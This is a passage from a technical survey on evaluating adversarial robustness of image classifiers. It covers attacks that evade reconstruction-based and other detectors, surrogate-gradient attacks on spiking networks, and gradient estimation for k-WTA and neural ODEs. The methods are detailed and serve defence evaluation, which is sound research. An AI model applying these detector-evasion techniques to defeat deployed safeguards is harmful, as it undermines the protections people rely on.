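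The number β, between 0 and 1, sets the first update's share of the step size c. With c = 0.01 and β = 0.75, the first update moves each pixel by 0.0075 and the second by 0.0025. A pixel moves by 0.01 if both updates push it the same way and by 0.005 if they push it in opposite directions. At β = 0.5, opposite updates cancel. Qin and colleagues tuned β separately for each model and dataset. For targeted attacks, they also tried adding the two losses together and taking a single step, but this worked less well.

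The table gives undetected rates for untargeted attacks.

| Dataset | ε | Capsules, ordinary PGD | Capsules, reconstructive PGD | Class-conditional convolutional network, reconstructive PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 0% | 37.9% | 87.7% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.1 | 51% | 75.5% | 86.0% |
| SVHN | 0.1 | 68% | 97.5% | 99.5% |

The capsule network does better on all three datasets, but its lead shrinks from about 50 points on MNIST to 2 on SVHN, where the detector stops almost nothing. Frosst and colleagues had warned that when images are more complex, two with similar content can be far apart in ℓ2 distance, which makes reconstruction error a poor test of whether an image belongs to a class.

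### Adding the vote attack

The first update raises a loss at the capsule network's output, so its gradient has to pass through the routing. Gu and colleagues replaced that loss with their vote loss, which is computed from the plain average of the votes. They kept the second update and tested the resulting attack on the original capsule network. Their results below are for Fashion-MNIST, again using untargeted PGD and a threshold that rejects 5% of clean images.

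| Network and target of the attack | Ignoring the detector: success | Undetected | Detection-aware: success | Undetected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, whole layer | 100% | 75.7% | 100% | 92.1% |
| Convolutional, class-conditional | 97.9% | 67.9% | 96.2% | 81.2% |
| Capsules, attack on outputs | 90.6% | 51.4% | 89.7% | 78.2% |
| Capsules, attack on votes | 94.7% | 55.3% | 95.6% | 86.1% |

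When the attacker targets the outputs, the capsule network has a lower undetected rate (78.2%) than the class-conditional convolutional network (81.2%). Targeting the votes instead raises the capsule network's rate to 86.1%, above the convolutional network's. The same change raises the capsule network's rate from 57.8% to 67.1% on MNIST and from 94.7% to 96.8% on SVHN.

These results don't show that the convolutional network is safer than the capsule network, because only the capsule network faced an improved attack and the two research groups got different results for the same convolutional design. Under PGD that ignored the detector, Qin and colleagues measured an undetected rate of 24% for that design, while Gu and colleagues measured 67.9%. Under the detection-aware attack, the figures were 86.0% and 81.2%. The capsule network no longer has an advantage on Fashion-MNIST, but differences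 of a few points in either direction mean little.

The problem may be worse than the 86.1% figure suggests. The detector reconstructs the image from a capsule that routing produces, so the gradient of the reconstruction error also passes through the routing loop, and the loop would obscure this gradient if it obscures the others.

### Images that change class for people too

The detector's designers reasonably reply that many of the images that get through are not adversarial examples. A perturbation budget is a proxy for requiring that a person would still give the image its original label. If an attacker turns a 5 into something that people read as a 0, the original label is no longer correct, so "0" is the right answer and accepting the image is the right result for the detector. On this view, a high undetected rate can even be a good sign, because the attacker could change the network's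 answer only by changing what the picture shows.

Frosst and colleagues first made the argument from SVHN images that they had altered to make the network classify them as zeros. Several of the images did look like zeros to a person. However, the attack could change each pixel by up to the step size multiplied by the number of steps. After 100 steps of 0.01, that limit covered the whole range from black to white, so the attacker could draw a zero.

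Qin and colleagues give better evidence because they fixed the budget at 25/255. They randomly sampled undetected attacks on SVHN and found that many of those on the capsule network resembled the target digit, while those on the convolutional networks rarely did. On Fashion-MNIST, the capsule network was much easier to fool when the two classes looked alike, as a shirt and a T-shirt do. The convolutional networks showed no such pattern. Gu and colleagues saw some digits change class at 12/255, though large digits and those with thin strokes often did not.

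In *Deflecting Adversarial Attacks*, Qin, Frosst and colleagues (2020) asked people to judge the images. They called an attack "deflected" if the resulting image looked like the target class, and they built a new capsule network to deflect more attacks. It combined the reconstruction threshold with two more detectors. One rejects an image if a losing capsule reconstructs it more closely than the winning capsule does. The other feeds the winning capsule's reconstruction back into the network and rejects the image if the predicted class changes.

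Participants recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, labelled SVHN digits without being told the purpose. Five people labelled each of 1,500 images, some clean and some attacked with a budget of 16/255. People chose the target class 69.7% of the time for successful, undetected black-box attacks on the capsule network, compared with 14.3% for successful black-box attacks on a convolutional network.

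That is a large difference, but it leaves several gaps:

- The 69.7% comes from black-box attacks. White-box attacks, which matter more for a claim of robustness, produced fewer deflected images.
- The convolutional network had no detector. Attacks on it never had to produce a good reconstruction, which may be what pushes an image towards the target class.
- The method section describes a percentage of the images that people labelled uniformly, while the conclusion describes a percentage of all undetected black-box attacks. If the first is right, the figure leaves out images on which people disagreed.
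- On CIFAR-10, Qin and colleagues concede that the attacked images do not reliably resemble the target class, even though they show hand-picked examples at 25/255.

It is also unclear whether capsules are responsible for this result. The SVHN network used a single round of routing, which gives all votes equal weight, so routing by agreement can't explain why its images changed class.

A better study would use the strongest white-box attacks available, including the vote attack, at a budget fixed in advance, and show people every image that got past the detectors. It would do the same for a convolutional network with the same detectors. Suppose 600 of 1,000 attacked images get through, and people give 360 of them the original label, give 180 the target label, and disagree about 60. The undetected rate is 60%, but only the 360 images that kept their original label, 36% of those attacked, are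 confirmed adversarial examples.

The attacker should then attack the 180 again. Even if people read one altered image as a 0, other successful changes to the same original might not have this effect. Nothing in the reconstructive attack favors changes that preserve what people see. A run that aimed at a different digit, or started from a different random point, might find a change that fools the network but not people. The designers' reply is evidence of robustness only if such attempts keep failing.

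### Covering the whole decision rule

A detector changes what counts as a successful attack, so the attacker's loss must change too. The loss must account for every step between the network's scores and the system's final answer, such as rejecting an image, relabeling it or combining several predictions. An attack that omits such a step optimizes the wrong objective, and running more iterations does not correct this.

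*Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)* (Yu, Feng and colleagues, March 2026) targets a defence that gives each of the K real classes a dummy partner, so the network has 2K output scores. Developers train the network to classify clean images of dogs as "dog" and attacked ones as "dummy dog". In use, a final rule converts "dummy dog" back to "dog".

An ordinary attack tries to push the score $z_y$ for the correct class below some other score. The easiest one to raise is often the dummy partner's. Suppose an image of a dog scores 5 for "dog", 2 for "dummy dog" and 3 for "cat". An attacker who changes these to 1, 6 and 3 has defeated the "dog" score, but the system still answers "dog". To succeed, the attacker must bring both dog scores below the score of another class:

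$$\max(z_y,\,z_{y+K}) \;<\; \max_{i\notin\{y,\,y+K\}} z_i$$

Yu and colleagues therefore raise a weighted sum of two cross-entropy losses, one for the correct class and one for its partner:

$$w\,L(\tilde z,\,y) + (1-w)\,L(\tilde z,\,y+K), \qquad w = \frac{1}{1+e^{-c\,(z_y-z_{y+K})}}$$

The weight w moves towards the higher of the two scores, and c sets how sharply it switches. The scores $\tilde z$ are the original scores divided by the gap between the two highest, which prevents the rounding errors that large scores can cause.

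On CIFAR-10 with perturbations of up to 8/255, the leading version of the defence kept 58.61% robust accuracy under AutoAttack. The new attack reduced this to 32.01% in 100 steps, and a 1,000-step version that also aimed at particular wrong classes reduced it to 29.52%. When the defence was combined with one of two other forms of adversarial training, robust accuracy fell from 57.18% to 31.32% with the first and from 50.18% to 39.83% with the second. Against the leading version, the new attack needed three steps to lower accuracy further than AutoAttack, which takes up to 4,900.

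An evaluator can follow the same rule more simply by merging each pair of scores into one, $\max(z_j, z_{j+K})$, and running AutoAttack on the K merged scores. The result would show how much of the drop comes from the correct objective and how much from the smooth weighting, which Yu and colleagues found more effective than a hard switch.

### When the objectives conflict

Including every condition in the loss may not be enough, because progress on one can undo progress on another. In the deflection study, Qin and colleagues added a term to the attacker's loss for each of the three detectors. Giving more weight to the second detector's term made the attack weaker, so they set that weight to zero, and the attack no longer optimized against that part of the decision rule. Its undetected rate on CIFAR-10 was 28.9% at 8/255, far below the roughly 98% for two earlier detectors, but a better way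 of handling the conflict might raise it.

In *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent*, Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues (2021) identify a cause they call perturbation waste. An attacker who minimises a weighted sum of the two losses may make an image pass the detector by a wide margin while the classifier still labels it correctly. The attacker has then used the perturbation budget on a condition that was already satisfied. There may be no single weight that works throughout the attack, because the best weight at the start can be wrong by the end.

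Their first remedy is selective PGD. At each step, the attacker tries to fool only the detector if the classifier already outputs the target class, and only the classifier otherwise.

The second is orthogonal PGD, which also removes the part of each step that would disturb the other condition. Let a be the gradient of the classifier's loss and b the gradient of the detector's suspicion score, both of which the attacker wants to reduce. The attacker replaces them with

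$$a_\perp = a - \frac{a\cdot b}{b\cdot b}\,b, \qquad b_\perp = b - \frac{a\cdot b}{a\cdot a}\,a$$

For example, let $a = (3, 4)$ and $b = (-1, 0)$. A step along $-a$ lowers the classifier's loss but raises the detector's suspicion score, because the two gradients have opposite signs in the first coordinate. The corrected gradient $a_\perp$ is $(0, 4)$. A step along $-a_\perp$ still lowers the classifier's loss and, if it is small enough, leaves the detector's score unchanged.

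Bryniarski and colleagues tested orthogonal PGD on four published detectors and selective PGD on three of them. The table gives the share of targeted attacks that succeeded at ε = 0.01, with each detector set to reject 5% of clean images.

| Detector | What it examines | Original evaluation | Selective PGD | Orthogonal PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypot | Traces of patterns planted during training | 2% | 99.8% | 100% |
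| Dense Layer Analysis | Activity inside the classifier | At most 13% | 83.0% | 37.4% |
| Sensitivity Inconsistency | Disagreement with a second classifier | At most 9% | 91.1% | 93.1% |
| Steganalysis | Relations between neighbouring pixels | 3% | – | 98.8% |

At a perturbation limit of 0.031, every attack Bryniarski and colleagues ran succeeded at least 99.6% of the time. Their steganalysis result is less direct than the others because they rebuilt that detector and replaced its classifier with a small neural network. Selective PGD did more than twice as well as orthogonal PGD on Dense Layer Analysis, so an evaluator should try both. Bryniarski and colleagues also warn against applying their attack blindly to new defences.

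The reconstructive attack on capsule networks predates these methods and wastes perturbation in the way their papers describe. It keeps reducing the reconstruction error after the error has fallen below θ, which pulls the image closer to the network's representation of the target class. Selective PGD would stop reducing the error once the detector accepted the image. It might therefore fool more networks and produce fewer images that people also see as a different class, which makes it a good test of the designers' reply.

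Developers can also use such attacks in training. *Fortify the Guardian, Not the Treasure* (2024) trains a detector on images optimised to evade it. An evaluator would then need a stronger attack than the one used in training.

### What a robust detector would imply

Before designing an attack, an evaluator can check whether a detector's claimed performance is plausible. *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) proves that anyone with a robust detector at distance ε could build a robust classifier at distance ε/2.

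Suppose a system accepts a clean image x and labels it correctly as y. Suppose also that it either rejects or correctly labels every image within ε of x. A new classifier, which never rejects anything, can use this system as follows:

1. Take an input z, which an attacker has made by moving x by at most ε/2.
2. Search all images within ε/2 of z for one that the system accepts.
3. Return the system's label for that image.

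The search always finds something, because x itself is within ε/2 of z. Every image it considers is within ε of x, so the system gives the label y to any of these images that it accepts. The new classifier is therefore correct. It would have to search far too many images to be usable, but the check only requires that it exist. If a detector implies a classifier much better than anyone has built, the evaluation of the detector is probably wrong. Tramèr applied this check to 14 published detectors and found that 12 implied robustness far beyond that of the best known classifiers.

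The capsule detector's MNIST result passes the check based on Tramèr's argument. Its undetected rate is 37.9% at ε = 0.3, so at most 62.1% of images can be safe, and the implied classifier's robust accuracy at ε = 0.15 can be no higher than that. This is below the 93.32% verified robust accuracy that the MNIST model by Zhang and colleagues achieves at ε = 0.3. The 28.9% from the deflection study can't be used in this calculation because that attack targeted one randomly chosen class per image, and Tramèr's argument requires the system to withstand attacks towards every wrong class.

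## Spiking networks: choosing a substitute derivative

The true gradient of a spiking network is zero almost everywhere, so gradient-based attacks rely on a substitute derivative. Their success depends heavily on which substitute the evaluator picks.

### How a spiking neuron computes

Most spiking image classifiers use leaky integrate-and-fire neurons. Each neuron keeps a running total called its membrane potential, u. At every time step t, it retains a fraction λ of the previous total, adds the new input I(t), and fires if the result reaches a threshold $V_{th}$:

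$$u(t) = \lambda\,u(t-1)\,\big(1-s(t-1)\big) + I(t), \qquad s(t) = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if } u(t)\ge V_{th}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The input I(t) is a weighted sum of the previous layer's spikes. The factor 1 − s(t−1) resets the total to zero after the neuron fires. When λ = 1, nothing leaks, and this is a plain integrate-and-fire neuron.

For example, suppose λ is 0.5, the threshold is 1, and the neuron receives a constant input of 0.6 for four steps. Its potential rises from 0.6 to 0.9 to 1.05, so the neuron fires at the third step, resets, and ends at 0.6. Any constant input between about 0.572 and 0.666 produces the same output, so the slope of the output with respect to the input is zero throughout that range. At 0.667, the neuron fires at the second and fourth steps instead.

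An ordinary image has no time dimension, so a spiking network needs a way to encode it over several time steps. Direct coding feeds in the same pixel values at every step. Poisson coding sends random pulses, and a brighter pixel is more likely to send one. An attacker needs EoT to handle this randomness, but can usually do without EoT when the network uses direct coding.

To compute a gradient, researchers unroll the network over time and work backwards from the loss. Each spike affects both the next layer and the neuron's own later potential, so the gradient follows both paths. At each firing decision, they replace the step function's derivative with a smooth surrogate gradient, which is BPDA applied to every neuron at every time step.

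### Sharp and flat surrogates

A common surrogate is based on the arctangent function. If x is the potential minus the threshold, then

$$g(x) = \frac{\alpha}{2\left[1+\left(\frac{\pi}{2}\alpha x\right)^2\right]}$$

The sharpness α controls how tightly the derivative concentrates around the threshold. The table compares two values of α with the real step for a neuron 0.5 above the threshold. The last row gives the integral of g, which is the smooth curve that the surrogate implicitly uses in place of the step.

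| | α = 2 | α = 10 | Real step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Derivative | 0.29 | 0.08 | 0 |
| Product over four such layers | 0.007 | 0.00004 | 0 |
| Value of the smoothed step | 0.82 | 0.96 | 1 |

The sharper surrogate is closer to the real step but almost eliminates the gradient after four layers. The flatter surrogate passes more gradient back, but it is the gradient of a network that behaves less like the real one. The products leave out the network's weights, which also multiply the gradient.

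A surrogate can weaken PGD because it shrinks the gradient along some paths much more than others. Shrinking every entry equally would not weaken the attack. With the flatter surrogate (α = 2), the derivative at the threshold is 1, about 3.5 times its value at a distance of 0.5. With the sharper one (α = 10), it is 5, about 63 times its value at that distance. If the surrogate is very sharp, the few neurons that happen to be close to firing determine the direction of the attack, and others that a larger change could have pushed over the threshold have almost no influence.

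### Why the training surrogate can mislead

The surrogate that developers used in training may not be good for finding adversarial changes to an image, because they chose it to help the network learn good weights. Evaluators will tend to use it by default, since it comes with the code.

In *Towards Effective and Sparse Adversarial Attack on Spiking Neural Networks*, Lun, Feng and colleagues (2025) trained the same spiking ResNet-18 with different surrogates, then attacked each version using several surrogates, with FGSM on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. The table gives attack success rates, so a higher number means a weaker network. A rectangular surrogate has a constant derivative within a window around the threshold and zero outside it.

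| Surrogate used in training | Same surrogate in the attack | Arctangent in the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Rectangular, width 1 | 52.36% | 68.56% |
| Rectangular, width 2 | 73.03% | 59.41% |
| Rectangular, width 0.5 | 29.25% | 65.35% |
| Triangular | 36.31% | 68.09% |

The network trained with the triangular surrogate looks about twice as robust when the attacker reuses that surrogate. The second row shows the opposite, so always switching to arctangent doesn't solve the problem either.

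The choice of surrogate matters most for networks that might be robust, because on an undefended network an attack stronger than single-step FGSM can make up for a poor surrogate. A difference of ten percentage points between surrogates under FGSM may mean little when PGD succeeds almost every time. On the width-1 network, PGD with the training surrogate succeeded on 99.81% of images. On an adversarially trained version, PGD succeeded on only 28.23% with the training surrogate, but on 62.16% with the surrogate that Lun and colleagues designed.

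Xu, Mahmood and colleagues (2022), in *Attacking the Spike*, found a larger gap. They used 40 steps of APGD at ε = 0.031 (about 8/255) to attack networks trained with HIRE, a method that adds adversarial noise to the input during training. On CIFAR-100, attacks using the surrogate associated with HIRE's training procedure succeeded on 68.0% of correctly classified images, and attacks using a piecewise-linear surrogate succeeded on 95.9%. The network's clean accuracy was 66.1%, so its robust accuracy was roughly 21% under the first attack and 3% under the second.

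No surrogate was best everywhere. On CIFAR-10, HIRE's own surrogate was the strongest of the eight tested. On one ImageNet network, a piecewise exponential surrogate was best, and attacks using it succeeded on every image at the largest budget. On a CIFAR-100 network, however, attacks using it succeeded on only 46.8% of images, compared with 99.3% for arctangent.

### Trying several surrogates

The simplest response is to attack with many surrogates and count an image as robust only if it survives all of them. Özdenizci and Legenstein (2023), in *Adversarially Robust Spiking Neural Networks Through Conversion*, introduced this ensemble attack to evaluate spiking networks built from adversarially trained ordinary networks. Schmolli, Baronig and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarially Robust Spiking Neural Networks with Sparse Connectivity*, also used it, varying the surrogate's shape and width.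 They warn that reusing the training surrogate in the attack can give a false sense of security.

An ensemble can't do worse than its best member on any image, as long as each attack runs with the same settings. It needs more compute with each added surrogate, and it still fails if all of them are poor. Each run also applies one surrogate to the whole network, although some neurons may need a sharp derivative and others a flat one.

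Xu and colleagues instead switch surrogates during the attack. At each step, their method tries every available surrogate and uses the one whose proposed change raises the loss most. This could find a sequence of changes that no single surrogate would produce, but choosing the largest immediate increase need not lead to the highest final loss. In later experiments by Wang and colleagues, discussed below, the surrogate that gave the highest loss early in the attack did not give the highest loss at the end.

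### Using firing rates

In *Rate Gradient Approximation Attack Threats Deep Spiking Neural Networks* (2023), Bu, Ding and colleagues avoid computing a derivative for each spike. They first tested whether spike timing matters by randomly shuffling the order of each neuron's output spikes. In one CIFAR-10 network, accuracy fell only from 93.06% to 92.21%. They concluded that the network mainly uses firing rates, the average number of spikes per time step.

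Their attack therefore computes the gradient through average rates. For an integrate-and-fire neuron with threshold θ, it treats the firing rate r as a straight-line function of average input I:

$$\frac{\partial r}{\partial I} = \begin{cases}\dfrac{1}{\beta\theta} & 0\le I\le \beta\theta\\[4pt] 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

With β set to 2 and a threshold of 1, the slope is 0.5 for any average input from 0 to 2. A leaky neuron needs two line segments because it fires rarely or never when the input is too small to overcome the leak. Its exact rate curve has an infinite slope where firing begins, which would make the gradient explode.

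On a VGG-11 network with integrate-and-fire neurons and eight time steps, FGSM at 8/255 succeeded on 86.28% of images with the training surrogate and 93.74% with the rate approximation. With five steps of PGD, the success rates were 99.49% and 99.83%. Bu and colleagues also varied the leak and found that, under their FGSM attack, spiking networks were never more robust than a comparable ordinary network. Earlier work had attributed extra robustness to the leak.

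In their results with Poisson coding, PGD did worse than FGSM, although it is normally the stronger attack. With the rate approximation, FGSM succeeded on 58.03% of images and PGD on 57.14%, and PGD also did worse with the training surrogate. Five PGD steps were evidently too few given the random input, so these figures overstate the network's robustness.

### Adapting to the neuron's potential

Lun and colleagues set the surrogate's width according to how much the membrane potential varies. If its standard deviation is σ, their potential-dependent surrogate is

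$$g(u) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi}\,\sigma}\exp\left(-\frac{(u-V_{th}-b)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

Widely spread potentials give a flat surrogate, and tightly clustered potentials give a sharp one. Most neurons fire less than half the time, so more potentials lie below the threshold than above it. The offset b, half of σ, moves the peak to the right so that neurons below the threshold don't dominate the gradient.

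Attacks using this surrogate succeeded more often than those using any fixed one in the FGSM experiment described above, with success rates of about 80% to 85% on the networks trained with fixed surrogates. The attacker doesn't need to know the training surrogate, which may not be included with a network distributed only for use. But the surrogate estimates σ from a batch of images, so it can't adjust to individual images or neurons.

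Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness for Spiking Neural Networks*, give each neuron its own sharpness for each image and time step, and update it throughout the attack. They first define how much of a surrogate's gradient has vanished at distance x from the threshold:

$$G(x) = \int_{-|x|}^{|x|} g(t)\,dt$$

The total area under g is 1, so G is the share of that area lying closer to the threshold than the neuron does. G is near 0 for a neuron well within the surrogate's range and near 1 for one in its tail. In the arctangent example, a neuron 0.5 from the threshold has G = 0.64 with α = 2 and G = 0.92 with α = 10. For the real step, G is 1 everywhere except at the threshold.

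The attacker chooses a limit A on the average value of G, then makes the surrogate as sharp as that limit allows. For arctangent, the sharpness α is ω divided by the neuron's average distance from the threshold, where $\omega = \frac{2}{\pi}\tan\left(\frac{\pi A}{2}\right)$. With A = 0.87, ω is about 3.07, so a neuron with an average distance of 0.5 gets a sharpness of about 6, and one with an average distance of 0.05 gets about 61.

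The average distance changes as the attacker alters the image, so Wang and colleagues track it. If $d_k$ is the neuron's distance at attack step k, they update a running average M, a running deviation D, and the sharpness:

$$M_k = \beta_1 M_{k-1} + (1-\beta_1)\,d_k$$

$$D_k = \beta_2 D_{k-1} + (1-\beta_2)\,|d_k-M_k|$$

$$\alpha_k = \frac{\omega}{M_k+\gamma D_k}$$

Both β values are 0.9 for direct coding, so each new distance makes up a tenth of the average. The γ term lowers the sharpness when the distance is unstable. For example, if M is 0.5, D is 0.1 and γ is 1.5, the term lowers the sharpness from about 6.1 to 4.7.

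They also replace PGD with a method called SA-PGD, because ordinary attacks had not converged after hundreds of steps even with the new surrogate. Let $h_k$ be the gradient at step k. The attacker keeps a running sum of recent gradients, m, and a running sum of their squares, v, and uses both to set each pixel's step:

$$m_k = \beta_m m_{k-1} + \frac{h_k}{\|h_k\|_1}, \qquad v_k = \beta_v v_{k-1} + \frac{h_k^2}{\|h_k^2\|_1}$$

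$$x_{k+1} = \Pi_\varepsilon\left(x_k + \mathrm{clip}\left(\eta_k\frac{m_k}{\sqrt{v_k}+\xi},\,-\eta_k,\,\eta_k\right)\right)$$

Here $\eta_k$ is the largest step allowed, ξ prevents division by zero, and Π projects the image back into the perturbation budget. PGD moves a pixel by the full step even when the direction is uncertain. In SA-PGD, a pixel whose gradient keeps changing sign has a small m and a large v, so it moves less.

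### What the adaptive attack found

Wang and colleagues tested networks trained on adversarial examples from five-step PGD. The CIFAR networks were 19-layer spiking ResNets with four time steps. The CIFAR10-DVS network was a nine-layer VGG with eight time steps, which classifies event-camera recordings of CIFAR-10 images. The attacks ran for 100 iterations with ε = 8/255.

The table gives success rates, and every column except the last uses APGD. HART is an earlier attack that combines firing rates with spike timing. RAT and SR are defences for spiking networks that add a penalty during adversarial training. TRADES is a common variant of adversarial training that balances clean accuracy against robustness.

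| Dataset and training | Clean accuracy | Firing rates | Potential-dependent | Training surrogate | HART | Adaptive | Adaptive, SA-PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, adversarial | 78.69% | 63.94% | 69.31% | 75.38% | 77.22% | 84.06% | 88.44% |
| CIFAR-10, RAT | 80.03% | 61.05% | 67.38% | 70.81% | 73.15% | 81.49% | 86.44% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial + SR | 77.93% | 52.62% | 56.20% | 60.82% | 65.77% | 73.76% | 77.00% |
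| CIFAR-10, TRADES | 81.06% | 56.97% | 59.15% | 66.27% | 70.63% | 75.91% | 79.56% |
| CIFAR-100, adversarial | 51.90% | 82.50% | 84.21% | 88.22% | 89.88% | 91.60% | 93.19% |
| CIFAR-100, TRADES | 57.08% | 78.99% | 79.17% | 84.27% | 86.07% | 87.57% | 89.22% |
| CIFAR10-DVS, adversarial | 79.70% | 32.10% | 33.40% | 36.10% | 35.40% | 47.00% | 49.10% |
| CIFAR10-DVS, TRADES | 76.60% | 30.70% | 32.70% | 34.20% | 34.00% | 36.20% | 36.80% |

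These figures are attack success rates rather than robust accuracies, and Wang and colleagues don't say whether they cover all test images or only those classified correctly before the attack. For the first row, the final attack leaves a robust accuracy of about 12% if the rates cover all images, or 9% if they cover only the correctly classified ones. APGD with the training surrogate leaves about 25% or 19%, so the final attack roughly halves the apparent robustness in either case.

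The firing-rate and potential-dependent surrogates do worse here than the training surrogate, contrary to the results in the papers that introduced them. Wang and colleagues suggest that those papers used too few PGD steps, which favoured surrogates that progress quickly at first. This is plausible, although the networks and training surrogates also differed. A surrogate that does best after ten steps may not be the best choice for a longer attack.

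Much of the improvement doesn't require a separate sharpness for every neuron. On the first network in the table, SA-PGD succeeded on 75.11% of images with the triangular surrogate from training. Tuning that surrogate's sharpness raised the success rate to 81.07%, and a tuned arctangent surrogate reached 84.04%. Adapting the arctangent's sharpness to each neuron raised it to 88.44%. Two-thirds of the gain came from choosing and tuning a fixed surrogate, which any evaluator could do with a simple search.

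The largest gap appeared with parallel spiking neurons, which have no reset and combine inputs from all time steps at once. On an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network of these neurons, SA-PGD succeeded on 78.62% of images with the training surrogate and 98.56% with the adaptive one. HART succeeded on only 43.43%, presumably because it assumes ordinary neuron dynamics.

The adaptive surrogate was not always best, so a careful evaluator would also run HART. With Poisson coding, HART succeeded on 63.60% of CIFAR-10 images and the adaptive surrogate on 62.84%, using EoT and 50 iterations.

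Even the strongest results in the table may overstate robustness. The loss began to level off only at around 1,000 iterations, and Wang and colleagues found that raising γ from 1.5 to 3.5 increased attack success on the first network from 88.44% to 89.30%. They also reported no gradient-free attack, such as Square Attack, which would have tested robustness without relying on a surrogate. Longer runs are practical, since a hundred steps on 256 images took 15.4 seconds, compared with 11.3 for the training surrogate, though the attack needed about 40% more memory.

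These findings also raise doubts about how developers train spiking networks. If developers generate training examples with five PGD steps and a poor surrogate, the network may learn to resist that attack without becoming much more robust. Thermometer encoding failed in a similar way. Wang and colleagues call for better training attacks but did not train a network against their own attack.

### Claims that still need retesting

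Wang and colleagues retested published training methods, including RAT (2022) and SR (2024), on networks they trained themselves. They did not test the converted networks of Özdenizci and Legenstein or of Schmolli and colleagues. Schmolli and colleagues' main PGD attack used ten steps for each surrogate. Their ensemble guards against a bad surrogate, but it doesn't show how well a much longer attack would work.

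Wang and colleagues also did not test the spiking object detector from *Fluently Lying*, which passed a check for gradient masking because white-box attacks were more effective than transferred ones. Bu and colleagues' VGG-11 network would have passed the same check, because with the training surrogate, black-box FGSM succeeded on 68.03% of images, well below the white-box rate. Yet switching to the firing-rate surrogate still made the white-box attack stronger.

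For a new spiking network, an evaluator could start by tuning the sharpness of two or three surrogate shapes, then add the adaptive surrogate and a gradient-free attack. The evaluator could run each attack until its success rate stops rising.

### Event cameras need another threat model

Each pixel in an event camera reports when its brightness rises or falls, so the camera produces a stream of events rather than complete pictures. Each event has a time, a position and a direction of change. Software usually groups the events into frames, which record either how many events occurred at each pixel or only whether any occurred.

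A budget of 8/255 makes little sense for such binary frames, because an entry can change only from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0. Lun and colleagues instead limit the number of changed entries, known as an ℓ0 budget. Their attack works as follows:

1. Use the surrogate gradient to shortlist entries whose change should help.
2. Change each shortlisted entry on its own, run the network, and measure what happens to the loss.
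3. Keep the changes that help, and repeat with a longer shortlist until the network makes a mistake.
4. Undo changes with little effect, as long as the network still gets the answer wrong.

The second step measures the effect of a real change, so it does not rely on a surrogate. With fewer than 800 changes, the attack succeeded on 82% of 100 correctly classified CIFAR10-DVS recordings. The success rate was 78% with the training surrogate. Each recording has ten frames of 128 × 128 pixels and two directions of brightness change, or 327,680 entries, so 800 changes affect less than 0.25% of them.

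The right surrogate depends on the attack. SpikeFool, an earlier attack on binary inputs, succeeded on 70% of the same recordings with the training surrogate but on only 8% with the potential-dependent one.

Spike-retiming attacks, which appeared in 2026, use a different threat model, in which the attacker moves existing events to different times without adding or deleting any. Suppose a pixel reports events in frames 2 and 7, and the attacker moves the second event to frame 5. The pixel still has two events, so a defence that monitors event counts won't detect the change. Under an ℓ0 budget, the move counts as two changes, one entry removed and one added, just as deleting the event and adding an unrelated one would. A retiming budget should instead limit how many events the attacker may move and how far.

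Attacks based on firing rates can't guide this search. Moving an event leaves the input's average rate unchanged, so the rate approximation predicts no effect. When Bu and colleagues randomly shuffled spikes inside their CIFAR10-DVS network, accuracy fell only from 77.00% to an average of 75.40% over ten runs. That small drop doesn't show that the prediction is nearly right for attacks, because an attacker would rearrange the input rather than the internal spikes, and would look for the worst rearrangement rather than a random one.

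### A discontinuous network without spikes

k-Winners-Take-All, which keeps only the k largest activations in each layer, creates a similar problem without spikes or time steps. Its developers argued that the many jumps in its output would deprive attackers of a useful gradient and so make the network more robust.

Suppose k is 1 and a layer's activations are 5, 4.9 and 1. The output is (5, 0, 0), and the ordinary gradient passes only through the first neuron. If a small change to the image shifts the activations to 4.95, 4.96 and 1, the output becomes (0, 4.96, 0). The gradient at the original image does not indicate that such a small change would make the second neuron the active one.

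Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, estimated a usable gradient by measuring the loss at many random points near the image. A standard estimate of this kind is

$$\nabla_x L \approx \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{L(x+\sigma z_i)-L(x-\sigma z_i)}{2\sigma}\,z_i$$

Each $z_i$ is a random direction, and σ sets how far the samples lie from the image. Few samples reach a jump if σ is too small, but if it is too large, the estimate describes images too different from the one under attack. With enough samples at a suitable distance, the average shows which way the loss tends to rise across many jumps. Pintor and colleagues used the same kind of smoothing in their repaired attack on this defence.

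Lun and colleagues also derived their surrogate for spiking networks from this formula, by adding random noise to a single neuron's membrane potential and averaging the resulting change in output. For normally distributed noise, this average is exactly their bell-shaped surrogate before they shift its peak. Smoothing each neuron takes much less computation than smoothing over images, because one backward pass gives the whole gradient, while smoothing over images takes many runs of the network. But the image-level estimate uses the real network at every sample, so it can reveal when a surrogate gives a gradient in the wrong direction.

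## Networks that solve an equation to produce their output

Neural ODEs and deep equilibrium models define their output as the solution of an equation, which a numerical solver finds. Attackers usually compute the gradient for the exact solution or an approximation to it. If the solver arrives at a different result, PGD may follow the wrong gradient.

### Two designs and their gradients

A residual network such as ResNet-18 adds a correction to its internal state at each layer, so that $z_{t+1} = z_t + f(z_t)$. A neural ODE shrinks these steps towards zero, which turns the network into an ordinary differential equation:

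$$\frac{dz(t)}{dt} = f_\theta(z(t), t)$$

The starting state z(0) holds the image or features extracted from it, and the output is the state z(T) at a chosen time T. Some solvers, such as Euler's method, take steps of a fixed size. An adaptive solver such as DOPRI5 makes two estimates of different accuracy at each step. If they agree within a tolerance, it accepts the step and may lengthen the next one. Otherwise it retries with a shorter step.

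The usual way to differentiate a neural ODE is the adjoint method. Let a(t) be the gradient of the loss with respect to the state at time t. It obeys a differential equation of its own, which a solver runs backwards from T to 0:

$$\frac{da(t)}{dt} = -\left(\frac{\partial f}{\partial z}\right)^{\!\top} a(t)$$

The backward solver uses its own steps, so its errors may differ from those of the forward pass. An attacker can instead differentiate through the forward solver's steps. That gradient can still be misleading if the solver is adaptive, because a small change to the image may add or remove a step.

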